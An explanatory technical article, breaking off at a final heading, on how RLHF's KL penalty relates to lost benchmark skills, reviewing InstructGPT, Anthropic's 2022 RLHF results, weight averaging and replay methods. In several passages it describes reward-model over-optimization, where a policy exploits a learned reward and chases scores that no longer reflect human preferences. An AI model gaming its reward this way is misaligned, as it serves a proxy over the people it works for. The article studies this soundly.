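# How benchmark losses in RLHF relate to KL divergence from the reference policy

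## What KL divergence measures in RLHF and how a skill loss is counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People tend to prefer the models it produces, but the training can also make a model worse at some tasks. When OpenAI applied the plain version of RLHF to GPT-3, the resulting models followed instructions better but scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading, commonsense and translation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, called this drop in scores an "alignment tax".

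Most RLHF training objectives include a penalty for moving away from a frozen earlier model. Researchers measure this movement as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, state the assumption that a small KL divergence is desirable because it implies that the earlier model's capabilities largely survive. This assumption has to be tested empirically, which requires being clear about what KL divergence measures and what counts as a lost skill.

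### The training pipeline and its objective

RLHF starts from a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the rest of the training into three steps, which InstructGPT illustrates.

In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by contractors. Next, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to score answers in line with those rankings. The difference between two answers' scores represents the log odds that a person prefers one to the other. In the reinforcement learning (RL) step that followed, the SFT model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward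 model scored the answers, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusted the model towards higher scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, and Lambert places it alongside SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer.

The model under training in the RL step is the policy, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The frozen model from which researchers measure its movement is the reference policy, usually the SFT model. Write π for the policy and ρ for the reference. In the form given by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the RL step looks for the policy that maximises

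average reward − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

where β is the KL coefficient, a setting that the researcher chooses. To get the KL divergence for a prompt, take a response from the policy, compute the logarithm of its probability under π divided by its probability under ρ, and average over many responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two models give identical distributions and positive otherwise.

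*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a study of how people compute KL in RL training, traces the KL penalty to 2017 work that aimed to preserve what a model had learned from its pretraining data. RLHF papers mostly give other reasons for using it. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model, in which the model pursues high scores that no longer reflect what people like. Rafailov and colleagues add that it preserves variety in the answers. A penalty can achieve these aims and still protect reading comprehension poorly.

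The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y given x) = ρ(y given x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response and r is its reward. The ideal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. It therefore only reweights responses that the reference policy could already produce.

### Why the coefficient is not the distance

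Take a prompt with only two possible responses, each with reference probability 0.5, and give them rewards of 1 and 0. With β = 1 the first response has weight 0.5 × e and the second 0.5 × 1, which rescales to 0.731 and 0.269. The KL divergence is then 0.731 × log(0.731/0.5) + 0.269 × log(0.269/0.5), or 0.111 nats. Other settings give:

| KL coefficient β | Rewards | Best policy | KL from reference (nats) |
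|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.731 / 0.269 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.881 / 0.119 | 0.328 |
| 0.1 | 1 and 0 | 0.99995 / 0.00005 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 0.881 / 0.119 | 0.328 |

Halving the coefficient β from 1 to 0.5 roughly triples the KL divergence. Reducing β further to 0.1 only about doubles it, because KL in this example cannot exceed log 2, about 0.693. The last row matches the row for β = 0.5 exactly because doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so a β of 0.1 in two papers is the same setting only if their rewards have the same scale.

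On that scale, a difference in quality that most people would barely notice can change the policy substantially. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two answers that people would prefer to some standard answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With ordinary reward-model scores and a KL coefficient of 1, the optimal policy's odds of giving the second answer rather than the first are about ten times the reference policy's.

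Real runs also stop short of the optimum. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* using a task with a known reward, which let them estimate the best possible policy. After two million training episodes, the trained policy was still clearly worse than that estimate, though longer training closed most of the gap. They also normalised their reward model to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference's samples, which fixes the scale problem. Even so, runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, by at most 2% per step, to reach a chosen KL of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment.

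Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) removed the KL penalty from most of their RL experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by setting β to zero. The solution above is undefined at β = 0, but KL still grew gradually, roughly with the square of the number of steps, so how far the policy moved from the reference depended on the length of the run. PPO limits how much each update can change the policy, and the learning rate sets the size of the updates. When Gao and colleagues added a penalty, it affected their measure of true quality much as stopping the run earlier would, though they warn that this could depend on other training settings.

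A paper that reports only β has therefore left out the distance.

### Direction, units and estimation

KL divergence is asymmetric, so "distance" is a loose word for it. The penalty in RLHF is reverse KL, which averages over the trained policy's samples, while forward KL averages over the reference policy's samples. For the best policy at β = 0.5 in the table, reverse KL is 0.328 nats and forward KL is 0.434 nats.

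The difference between forward and reverse KL matters for lost skills. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by a certain method in one response out of ten, and training removes that method completely while keeping the other responses in the same proportions. Reverse KL is then −log 0.9, about 0.105 nats. Forward KL is infinite, because the reference still produces responses that have become impossible under the trained policy. As Lambert explains, reverse KL becomes large when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference puts little. It is much less sensitive to things the model has stopped doing.

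KL divergence can be reported per response or per token, and the two figures can rank models differently. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log ratio is a sum of per-token terms, and KL per response grows with length. At 0.08 nats per token, a 300-token answer has a KL of 24 nats. The 10 nats in the sentiment experiment were spread over continuations of 24 tokens, which is about 0.42 nats per token. The 300-token model has therefore moved further from the reference policy per response, but much less per token.

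Nobody computes the KL divergence exactly, because the sum runs over every possible string. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to sample responses from the policy and average their log ratios. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true KL cannot. In the example with β = 1, the likelier response contributes +0.38 and the other −0.62, so a batch with too many of the less likely response gives a negative estimate. A popular correction by John Schulman adds ρ/π − 1 to each term, which changes those contributions to 0.06 and 0.24. It keeps the expected value the same but does not always reduce the noise. Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact KL over all possible next tokens at each position in a sampled response, which is never noisier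 than the plain average.

In published figures, Schulman's estimate is correct only if it was computed on text sampled from the policy itself. On any other text, it estimates neither direction of the KL divergence, according to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. Many implementations also clip extreme log ratios to keep training stable, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that this clipping adds its own error.

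### Best-of-n sampling as a yardstick

How much is 10 nats? A useful comparison comes from best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: draw n responses from the reference policy, score them with the reward model, keep the best. The KL divergence of this procedure from the reference is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, that is about 1.8 nats, rising to about 6 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried. A best-of-n sampler would need at least 72 billion draws to reach the 24 nats of the 300-token example.

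Many papers treated the formula as an exact value until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has the same two equally likely responses as the table above. The true KL there never exceeds log 2, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is close to exact when every response is improbable and n is not too large, which is roughly true for long answers.

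The yardstick gives only a rough sense of how large a KL value is. Gao and colleagues found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to gain the same reward, and they advise against using KL to compare different optimization methods. A policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, which raises KL for no gain. It can also change its behaviour substantially through a small, targeted shift. If KL is an unreliable measure of optimization across methods, it may also be an unreliable measure of damage across them.

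### What counts as a lost skill

A benchmark regression is a drop in score, relative to a named earlier model, on a test that the training did not target. Its size depends heavily on which earlier model is used. Suppose a pretrained model scores 70 on a test, the SFT model made from it scores 64, and the final RLHF model scores 62. The regression is eight points relative to the pretrained model and two relative to the SFT model. If the SFT model is also the reference policy, KL divergence was zero when RL began, so it cannot explain the six points lost during SFT.

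Ouyang and colleagues report InstructGPT's regressions relative to GPT-3, but their KL penalty measures divergence from the SFT model. Relating the regressions to the KL divergence requires measuring both against the same model or splitting the benchmark loss by training stage.

The benchmark inputs are also quite different from the training prompts over which researchers average KL during training. For InstructGPT, those prompts were customers' requests, nearly half of them for generating text. A policy can stay close to the reference policy on such requests and still move far from it on a benchmark's French sentences.

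Eight tests recur in this literature:

| Test | Task |
|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Answer questions about a Wikipedia passage, or recognise that the passage has no answer |
| DROP | Answer questions about a passage that require counting, sorting or arithmetic |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most plausible continuation of a short everyday scene |
| WMT French to English | Translate sentences, scored by overlap with a human translation |
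| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects |
| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions, often from memory alone |
| GSM8K | Solve primary-school arithmetic word problems in several steps |
| IFEval | Follow instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count |

### What the published plots show

The plots used as evidence on KL and skills look alike but show different things. Some, such as the InstructGPT sweep, plot benchmark scores against the KL coefficient. These show whether increasing the penalty restores a score, which is what an engineer wants to know, but they don't show each run's KL from the reference policy. A higher coefficient should mean a smaller KL if all else is equal, so one can guess the order of the points along a KL axis, but not their spacing. Even the order is uncertain because of the variation between seeds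 that Ziegler and colleagues saw.

Papers far more often plot reward, or how often a judge prefers the new model, against measured KL. Beirami and colleagues call such curves customary for comparing alignment methods. Gao and colleagues drew them for PPO and best-of-n sampling, with KL on a square-root scale. Wang and colleagues trained policies with many different coefficients and plotted each one's win rate against the KL it reached. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) does the same for direct preference optimization (DPO) and its relatives, which train on preference pairs without a separate reward model or RL loop. These plots have the right horizontal axis for studying benchmark losses, but their vertical axis is the quality that training was trying to improve, or a close stand-in for it. A curve that rises and then falls is evidence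 about the reward model, but it provides very little information about performance on a benchmark such as DROP.

Only a plot of benchmark scores against measured KL shows directly how the two are related, and few such plots exist. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, relates losses on earlier tasks to KL measured on the new task's prompts. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, checks the same relation in its own experiments, with KL estimated from 100 examples. Both use forward KL from the initial model, whereas the RLHF penalty is reverse KL, so even a tight relation in their data would not necessarily hold for the reverse KL that RLHF controls.

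## The view that a stronger KL penalty does not restore lost skills

The best-known evidence that KL penalties protect skills poorly comes from the InstructGPT paper, which OpenAI published in March 2022. To reduce the alignment tax, Ouyang and colleagues tried holding the policy closer to its reference by raising the KL coefficient to a hundred times their usual setting. Neither of the two benchmark scores they were tracking fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. When they instead mixed pretraining text into the RL step, both scores recovered with little loss of reward. GPT-3 is a very old model and its absolute scores matter little today, but the comparison between the two remedies is still worth understanding.

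### What GPT-3 lost and gained

OpenAI trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The scores below are for the largest, with a few worked examples in each prompt (the "few-shot" setting). PPO here means plain RLHF. PPO-ptx adds the pretraining mix and is the version OpenAI normally meant by InstructGPT.

| Test (175B models, few-shot) | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
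| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |

Relative to GPT-3, plain PPO lost almost 18 points on SQuADv2, 13 on translation and 7.5 on DROP. Mixing in pretraining data recovered all of the SQuADv2 loss and about three quarters of the other two. With this change, the model also scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag.

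Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.53 on DROP, PPO scored 13.08, and PPO-ptx, which mixes pretraining data into PPO training, scored 15.23. The mix therefore recovered about 2 of the 14 points lost. On SQuADv2 in the same setting, it recovered 16 of the 21 points lost.

Other scores rose under plain PPO. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative went from 25% for GPT-3 to 75%. The model also got better at judging whether a passage supports a conclusion (from 61% to 71%) and slightly better at summarising news, while its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of short texts did not change. These results all came from one model with one average KL divergence from its reference, and nobody could have predicted from that average that a reading comprehension score would fall by a quarter while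 the truthfulness score tripled.

### The two remedies

Ouyang and colleagues varied the KL coefficient on the 1.3B model, with the pretraining mix turned off and GPT-3 as the reference policy instead of the supervised model. They tried coefficients up to 2.0, compared with a default of 0.02. Performance on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully returned to GPT-3's level, and a large coefficient substantially reduced the reward on held-out prompts. They briefly note that the choice of reference, GPT-3 or the supervised model, made little difference.

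The pretraining mix adds a third term to the RL objective:

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ ρ) + γ · average log π(x) over pretraining text

In each training step, the policy answered a batch of customers' prompts, and PPO computed an update meant to raise the reward. OpenAI also ran the policy on random passages from GPT-3's pretraining data and computed the ordinary pretraining update, which makes each next token more probable. They multiplied this update by γ and added it to the PPO update.

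In the 1.3B model, a γ of 20 or more restored scores on both SQuADv2 and DROP. Raising γ lowered the reward on held-out prompts, but only slightly at the values that restored the scores, and human ratings hardly depended on the exact setting. OpenAI used 27.8 for all three model sizes. The mix used eight pretraining examples for every RL response, which doubled the training time. With only four, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text over the run.

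PPO-ptx also reversed some of PPO's gains in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, the 1.3B version of GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 19% of the time, plain PPO raised this to 52%, and PPO-ptx managed only 29%. The loss was much smaller at 175B, from 75% with PPO to 69% with PPO-ptx. The added term in PPO-ptx rewards the model for predicting internet text, so it presumably preserves whatever that text supports, including popular errors.

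Mixing in pretraining text also did not prevent the losses permanently. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3B model with this mix for 512,000 responses instead of the usual 256,000, using three random seeds. Its SQuADv2 and DROP scores began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. So the amount of RL also matters, even when every step includes pretraining text.

The KL penalty was still useful with the mix in place. Human ratings were best at a coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. This fits OpenAI's original reason for the penalty, which was to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

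### Why the text may matter more than the strength

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the pretraining data itself is critical for keeping the pretrained model's capabilities, so the choice of text used to constrain the model during training matters more than the strength of the constraint.

A plausible mechanism is the mismatch between training prompts and benchmark inputs. The KL penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' requests, so it misses any damage to translation or reading comprehension that doesn't show up in those responses. A larger coefficient gives this comparison more weight but doesn't add new inputs. Pretraining text does add new inputs, including encyclopaedia articles and some French.

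Strongly penalizing differences from GPT-3 on customers' requests also works against the purpose of the training. When OpenAI asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of further story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Penalizing the model for differing from GPT-3 on that kind of prompt partly penalizes it for following the instruction, which would explain why the reward fell so much. This conflict does not arise on random web pages.

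However, the two remedies are less distinct than they look, because mixing in pretraining data is itself close to a KL penalty. Raising the policy's average log probability on text from some distribution lowers the forward KL from that distribution to the policy by the same amount, because training cannot change the entropy of the text. GPT-3 approximates the distribution of its pretraining text, so OpenAI compared reverse KL on customers' requests with something like forward KL on pretraining text. These differ in both text and direction, and reverse KL barely increases when a model stops doing something it used to do. The InstructGPT experiments can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the direction.

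### What the sweep leaves open

A strong enough penalty should make the policy behave like its reference, at least on the prompts where the penalty applies. The formula for the best policy gives an idea of whether a coefficient of 2.0 was strong enough. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by exp(1/β), where β is the coefficient. In OpenAI's reward model, a one-point lead corresponds to an answer that people would prefer about 73% of the time. At the default coefficient of 0.02, the factor is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, so the penalty hardly restrains the best policy. At 2.0, it is e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the rewards of GPT-3's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best policy at 2.0 has a KL from GPT-3 of 1/(2β²), or an eighth of a nat per response.

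A run that reached this optimum would have answered customers almost exactly as GPT-3 does. The 1.3B model may have come that close and still done worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, which would strongly support OpenAI's interpretation. Or it may never have come that close. The run started from a supervised model that already differed from GPT-3, so it had to move back toward GPT-3. PPO also relies on noisy estimates of the penalty from sampled tokens, and a coefficient of 2.0 makes that noise a hundred times larger than the default does. There is no way to tell which happened without measured KL values.

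The sweep also covers only the smallest of the three models and two reading comprehension tests. It leaves out translation, where plain PPO hurt performance nearly as much as on SQuADv2. Model size may matter a good deal, since Anthropic reported a month later that its larger models lost little or no performance.

The SFT column in the table describes a different model from the one PPO started from, so it can't be used to divide the SQuADv2 loss into about 4 points from SFT and 14 from RL. OpenAI trained the model in that column for 16 epochs (passes through the data) on its contractors' example answers. PPO started from a supervised model that had only two epochs of training and a 10% share of pretraining data.

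At 1.3B, this changes which training stage appears to have caused the loss. GPT-3 scored 58.86 on few-shot SQuADv2 at that size, the 16-epoch SFT model 46.62 and plain PPO 48.11. The 1.3B policy in the longer runs began above GPT-3 on this test, so the model from which PPO actually started had apparently lost nothing, and the whole loss under plain PPO would have come during RL. The three scores alone would suggest instead that SFT caused all of the loss and RL recovered a little of it. Publishing scores after every stage, as some open training recipes do, avoids this confusion.

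### Weight averaging and other ways to hold a model in place

OpenAI compared the KL penalty with one alternative. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared it with another, which involves no extra training at all. They took the model before RLHF and the model after it, and set every weight to a point in between:

averaged weights = (1 − α) · weights before RLHF + α · weights after RLHF

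Moving α from 0 to 1 traces a curve of reward against benchmark score, from the old model to the new one.

Their main model was OpenLLaMA-3B, an open reproduction of Meta's Llama. They fine-tuned it on conversations with instructions, then applied RLHF using Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured benchmark losses relative to the fine-tuned model, which was also the reference for the KL penalty. The losses and the KL divergence therefore have the same baseline, unlike in InstructGPT. As the reward rose during training, reading comprehension and translation scores fell steadily, while commonsense scores rose at first and then fell.

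Lin and colleagues tried KL coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for PPO. Larger coefficients preserved more of the benchmark scores but lowered reward. Model averaging preserved considerably more at the same reward. These results are consistent with OpenAI's view that using the penalty to keep skills loses a lot of reward, though they also show that the penalty preserves some skills.

The PPO runs were unstable, though. Across more than 20 runs, Lin and colleagues saw the model collapse before reaching its highest reward when the KL coefficient was below 0.05, and they reported the best of three seeds. Their coefficients spanned a factor of four, whereas OpenAI raised its coefficient by a factor of a hundred. More stable PPO training might have made the penalty look better.

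They tested a longer list of methods with rejection sampling, a simpler form of RLHF in which the policy trains on its own best-of-32 answers. The list included:

- stopping early
- penalties on the change in the weights
- low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which confines training to small added matrices
- distillation, which penalises differences between the old and new models' output probabilities and so comes closest to a KL penalty

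Each method reduced the losses but also lowered reward somewhat. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the other methods. One reason may be that averaging acts directly on the weights, and so moves the model back toward its earlier behavior on every input, including inputs unlike any training prompt.

Mixing in pretraining text worked less well for Lin and colleagues than for OpenAI. They used up to four times as much of it as RLHF data, and it beat averaging on reading comprehension but lost on commonsense questions and translation. Their largest sample was 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.1% of OpenLLaMA's training text, and they suspect that this was too little to cover every skill. OpenAI's results were uneven in the same way, with SQuADv2 fully restored and translation still three points down. OpenAI had tuned its mix on two reading comprehension tests, the category where Lin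 and colleagues found that pretraining text works best.

They also tested averaging on a larger model, Zephyr-7B-β, which other developers had made from Mistral-7B using DPO. Averaging with a different ratio for each group of layers raised its reading score from 37.47 to 38.93, its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23, and its win rate on a helpfulness test from 8.1% to 9.3%. They did not vary the KL penalty on this model, so only the OpenLLaMA-3B results compare the penalty with averaging.

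A later paper, *Retaining by Doing*, compares runs with a KL coefficient of 0.05 to runs with no KL penalty, on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. All used RLVR with GRPO, an RL algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. With or without the penalty, the models learned about as much and lost about as much on other tasks, except when Llama models trained on IFEval.

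That is weaker evidence against the penalty than it seems, because RL did little damage for the penalty to prevent. Among the 7B and 8B models, RL changed the average score on other tasks by half a point or less in five of the six combinations of model and task. The sixth, Llama on IFEval, lost 3.4 points, and it was also the only one where the penalty made a visible difference.

### A KL penalty on replayed text

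If the choice of text is what counts, a KL penalty should work well once it applies to the right text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested this in May 2026. They keep a frozen copy of the old model and have it generate text, with no prompt beyond the marker that opens a document. While the new model trains on its new task, it also processes this replayed text, and the training loss includes a penalty:

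total loss = loss on the new task + λ · forward KL from the old model on the replayed text

In one experiment, a model with 205 million parameters was pretrained on general web text and then fine-tuned on mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning damaged its predictions on web text. The KL penalty came closest to preventing this, and it worked as well on text the model had generated itself as on the real pretraining data. Ordinary training on the replayed text, as in OpenAI's mix, was only slightly worse.

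The two methods gave different results in a more realistic test. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured how far its scores fell on MMLU and two other sets of multiple-choice questions. Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data, so they used either text generated by Llama or the public training data of another model, OLMo 3. The KL penalty almost eliminated the drop with either dataset. Ordinary training on the OLMo data caused a larger drop than using no replay.

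They explain that ordinary training on someone else's corpus teaches the model a new distribution, while the KL penalty only trains it to keep its old predictions on that text. OpenAI never faced this problem because it had GPT-3's own pretraining data. The result also refines Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion by showing that other text can replace the original data, provided that the text is broad and the old model supplies the targets.

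So KL penalties can protect skills, and the InstructGPT sweep is evidence against only one kind, computed on the prompts of the new task. These results apply to RLHF only to a limited extent, because Marek and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, mostly with models of 46 million parameters or fewer. They also did not test a reverse KL penalty on the new task's prompts, so it remains unclear whether the text used to compute the penalty or the direction of the KL divergence makes the difference. They found that replay fails when a model has no spare capacity. A model with 6 million parameters, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could not improve its Spanish without losing English at any penalty strength. The same kind of model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish and keep its English.

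In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (November 2026), Shen, Milani and colleagues compared replay with the usual reverse KL penalty in RL itself. They trained models on maths and coding problems with checkable answers, and found that a model often loses the ability to solve a problem it could solve earlier in the same run. Their replay method stores correct answers as they appear and keeps training the model on them, which amounts to reducing the forward KL from the stored answers to the policy.

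Before RL, Qwen2.5-3B solved 63.6% of maths problems at least once in 64 attempts. Standard RL lowered this to 54.0%, and replay kept it at 62.7%. Shen and colleagues then tried KL coefficients of 0.001 and 0.01 in place of replay. On maths, both slowed learning, and the model still forgot more than it did with replay. On coding, the model trained with the larger coefficient could still solve most of the problems it had previously solved within 64 attempts, but it learned much less.

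They attribute the difference to what the reference policy can already do. A penalty that pulls the model back toward its starting point cannot protect a solution it discovered during RL. On coding, the starting models already solved over 80% of the problems within 64 attempts, so the reference already had most of the ability that needed protecting. The coding prompts in training also resembled those in the test, whereas InstructGPT's customer requests did not resemble its reading comprehension tests. A reverse KL penalty seems to preserve a skill when the reference has it and the training prompts exercise it, but even then it slows learning. Shen and colleagues measured forgetting only within the training domain, so their coding result does not show that the same penalty would have protected performance on an unrelated benchmark.

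## The view that large models lose little and need almost no KL penalty

In April 2022, a month after OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Anthropic reported very different results. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. They used a KL coefficient one-twentieth of OpenAI's and mixed no pretraining text into the RL step. They answered the question of whether alignment training harms the capabilities of large models with "an almost-categorical no". The small models got worse at standard benchmarks, but the two largest did as well as before or better on nearly all of them.

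These models are long out of date, but the claim still matters. If it is right, an engineer with a large enough model can mostly stop worrying about how KL divergence affects the model's skills.

### How Anthropic's training differed

Anthropic skipped the stage in which OpenAI trained on answers written by contractors. It instead used context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. Bai and colleagues placed example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before ordinary passages of text and recorded the 52B model's next-token probabilities. They then trained models of every size to match those probabilities without seeing the conversations. They regard this method as closer to prompting than to SFT.

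Crowdworkers then chatted with the models and picked the better of two replies, or the more harmful one when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic trained a reward model, which it calls a preference model, on these choices and then used PPO to train the language models to score highly on it.

| | OpenAI, March 2022 | Anthropic, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 175B | 52B |
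| Stage before RL | SFT on written answers | Context distillation |
| KL coefficient | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Pretraining text during RL | Yes, in PPO-ptx | None |
| Tests with the largest losses | SQuADv2, translation, DROP | TriviaQA, among large models |

Half of the text for context distillation came from the pretraining data, so Anthropic's models did see some of that data after pretraining, but only before RL. The loss was a forward KL divergence, with targets from the prompted 52B model. This training resembles the replay penalty that Marek and colleagues later found effective, although Anthropic's aim was to teach the model the behaviour that the prompt produced.

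### A penalty worth a tenth of a point

Bai and colleagues report that KL from the initial policy typically stayed below 100 nats. At 100 nats, a coefficient of 0.001 subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Anthropic's reward is on a log-odds scale, so a 0.1-point lead corresponds to a reply that people would prefer

1 / (1 + e^−0.1) = 52.5%

of the time. A policy could therefore go all the way to 100 nats and pay for it with an improvement that people would barely notice. OpenAI's rewards are on the same scale, and its coefficient of 0.02 would charge 2 points for the same distance, which corresponds to an 88% preference. Bai and colleagues thought their penalty had little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

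The 100-nat ceiling is very loose, since a best-of-n sampler would need more than 10^43 draws to reach it. The policies did stay below it, but the penalty can't have been the reason. With a coefficient of 0.001, each extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds by e^1000 under the policy that maximizes penalized reward.

The size of the updates and the length of the run more likely limited how far the model moved from its reference. Anthropic set the learning rate to a hundredth of its pretraining value. Gao and colleagues note that PPO in effect penalises KL from a recent version of the policy, which also makes KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. In their experiments, this implicit penalty seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit one, and they say they don't know why. Anthropic's result is therefore evidence that a run can do without the explicit penalty,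 but not that a model can move any distance from its reference without losing skills.

### Benchmark results by model size

Bai and colleagues tested their models on MMLU, HellaSwag, TriviaQA, three sets of multiple-choice science questions, and Lambada, where the model predicts the last word of a passage. When the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the small models' average score across these tests and raised the average for the 13B and 52B models. The larger models' average stayed about level when the prompt did contain examples. Bai and colleagues put the boundary between the models that RLHF hurt and those it helped at roughly 10 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, however, even the large models did not improve.

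The pattern of gains suggests that RLHF mostly helped the large models recognise what a question required. Worked examples give a pretrained model the same information, and the RLHF model's advantage disappeared once the pretrained model had them.

Results on programming fit this reading. Anthropic took models that it had fine-tuned on Python code, gave them its usual RLHF on conversations, and tested them on HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions. The feedback data contained hardly any code, so RLHF was not aimed at this skill. Again the small models got worse and the large ones better. The 52B model improved whether it had one attempt at a problem or 100, even with sampling settings tuned for each model. The gain at 100 attempts is fairly good evidence that RLHF had not removed rarer solutions, since such a loss should show up when a model has many attempts. However, prompting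 the original code model with a few example conversations, including some coding, improved its score more than RLHF did.

Bai and colleagues did find that one measurement got worse after RLHF. They tested how well their code models predicted good and bad answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. After RLHF, the models were better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones but worse at predicting either kind. Forward KL from human text to the model had therefore grown, which is the kind of loss that OpenAI's pretraining mix works directly against. Even so, the large models' scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, rose.

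### Why reward follows the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues also found that reward rose almost linearly with the square root of KL for much of training. They attribute this to small policy changes affecting reward to first order but KL only to second order.

To see this, write the new policy as a small change to the reference:

π(y) = ρ(y) · (1 + ε · h(y))

Here h says which responses become more or less likely, and ε is the size of the change. The probabilities must still add up to one, so h averages zero over the reference's responses. The change in average reward is

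ε · average of h(y) · r(y)

which is proportional to ε. For KL, the average log ratio has a first-order part, ε times the average of h, and that part is zero. What remains is approximately

KL ≈ (ε²/2) · average of h(y)²

Doubling the change thus doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL, so the gain is proportional to √KL. The argument also assumes that the reference isn't already at a peak of the reward, where the first-order gain would vanish too.

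Bai and colleagues infer from the straight line that most of RLHF stays in the region of small changes. They tentatively suggest that training in this region may only focus the model on some of its existing behaviours rather than teach it new ones. That would be reassuring about skills, but the inference is weak because a nearly straight line is compatible with a very large change in the policy. In the earlier example of two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the gain in reward divided by √KL is 0.71 for a tiny change, 0.69 at β = 1, 0.67 at β = 0.5 and 0.60 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1 the policy gives one response 99.995% of the time, yet the ratio has fallen by only about 15%.

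The relation also concerns reward, not benchmarks. Applied to a benchmark score, the same expansion predicts that the score will change in proportion to √KL as long as the policy keeps moving in one direction, but it doesn't give the slope or even its sign. RL moves the policy in a direction that raises reward, and translation may get better, get worse or stay the same as a result. If a score does fall in proportion to √KL, it falls most per nat early in training, so moving from 0 to 1 nat lowers it as much as moving from 1 to 4.

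Gao and colleagues followed reward much further. They let a 6B reward model play the part of the human judges and trained policies against smaller reward models that imitated it. The imitation's score kept rising during RL, while the true reward rose and then fell. With d for √KL, the true reward followed

true reward = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. According to this curve, the true reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back to its starting level at e times that value, or about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The formula does fail very close to zero, where its slope becomes infinite.

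An explicit KL penalty raised the proxy reward model's score at a given KL but not the true reward, so it did not shift this curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* later found that the same formula fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Both results support Anthropic's doubts about the penalty as a way to improve answers, but neither includes a test outside the training target.

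### Is it size or distance?

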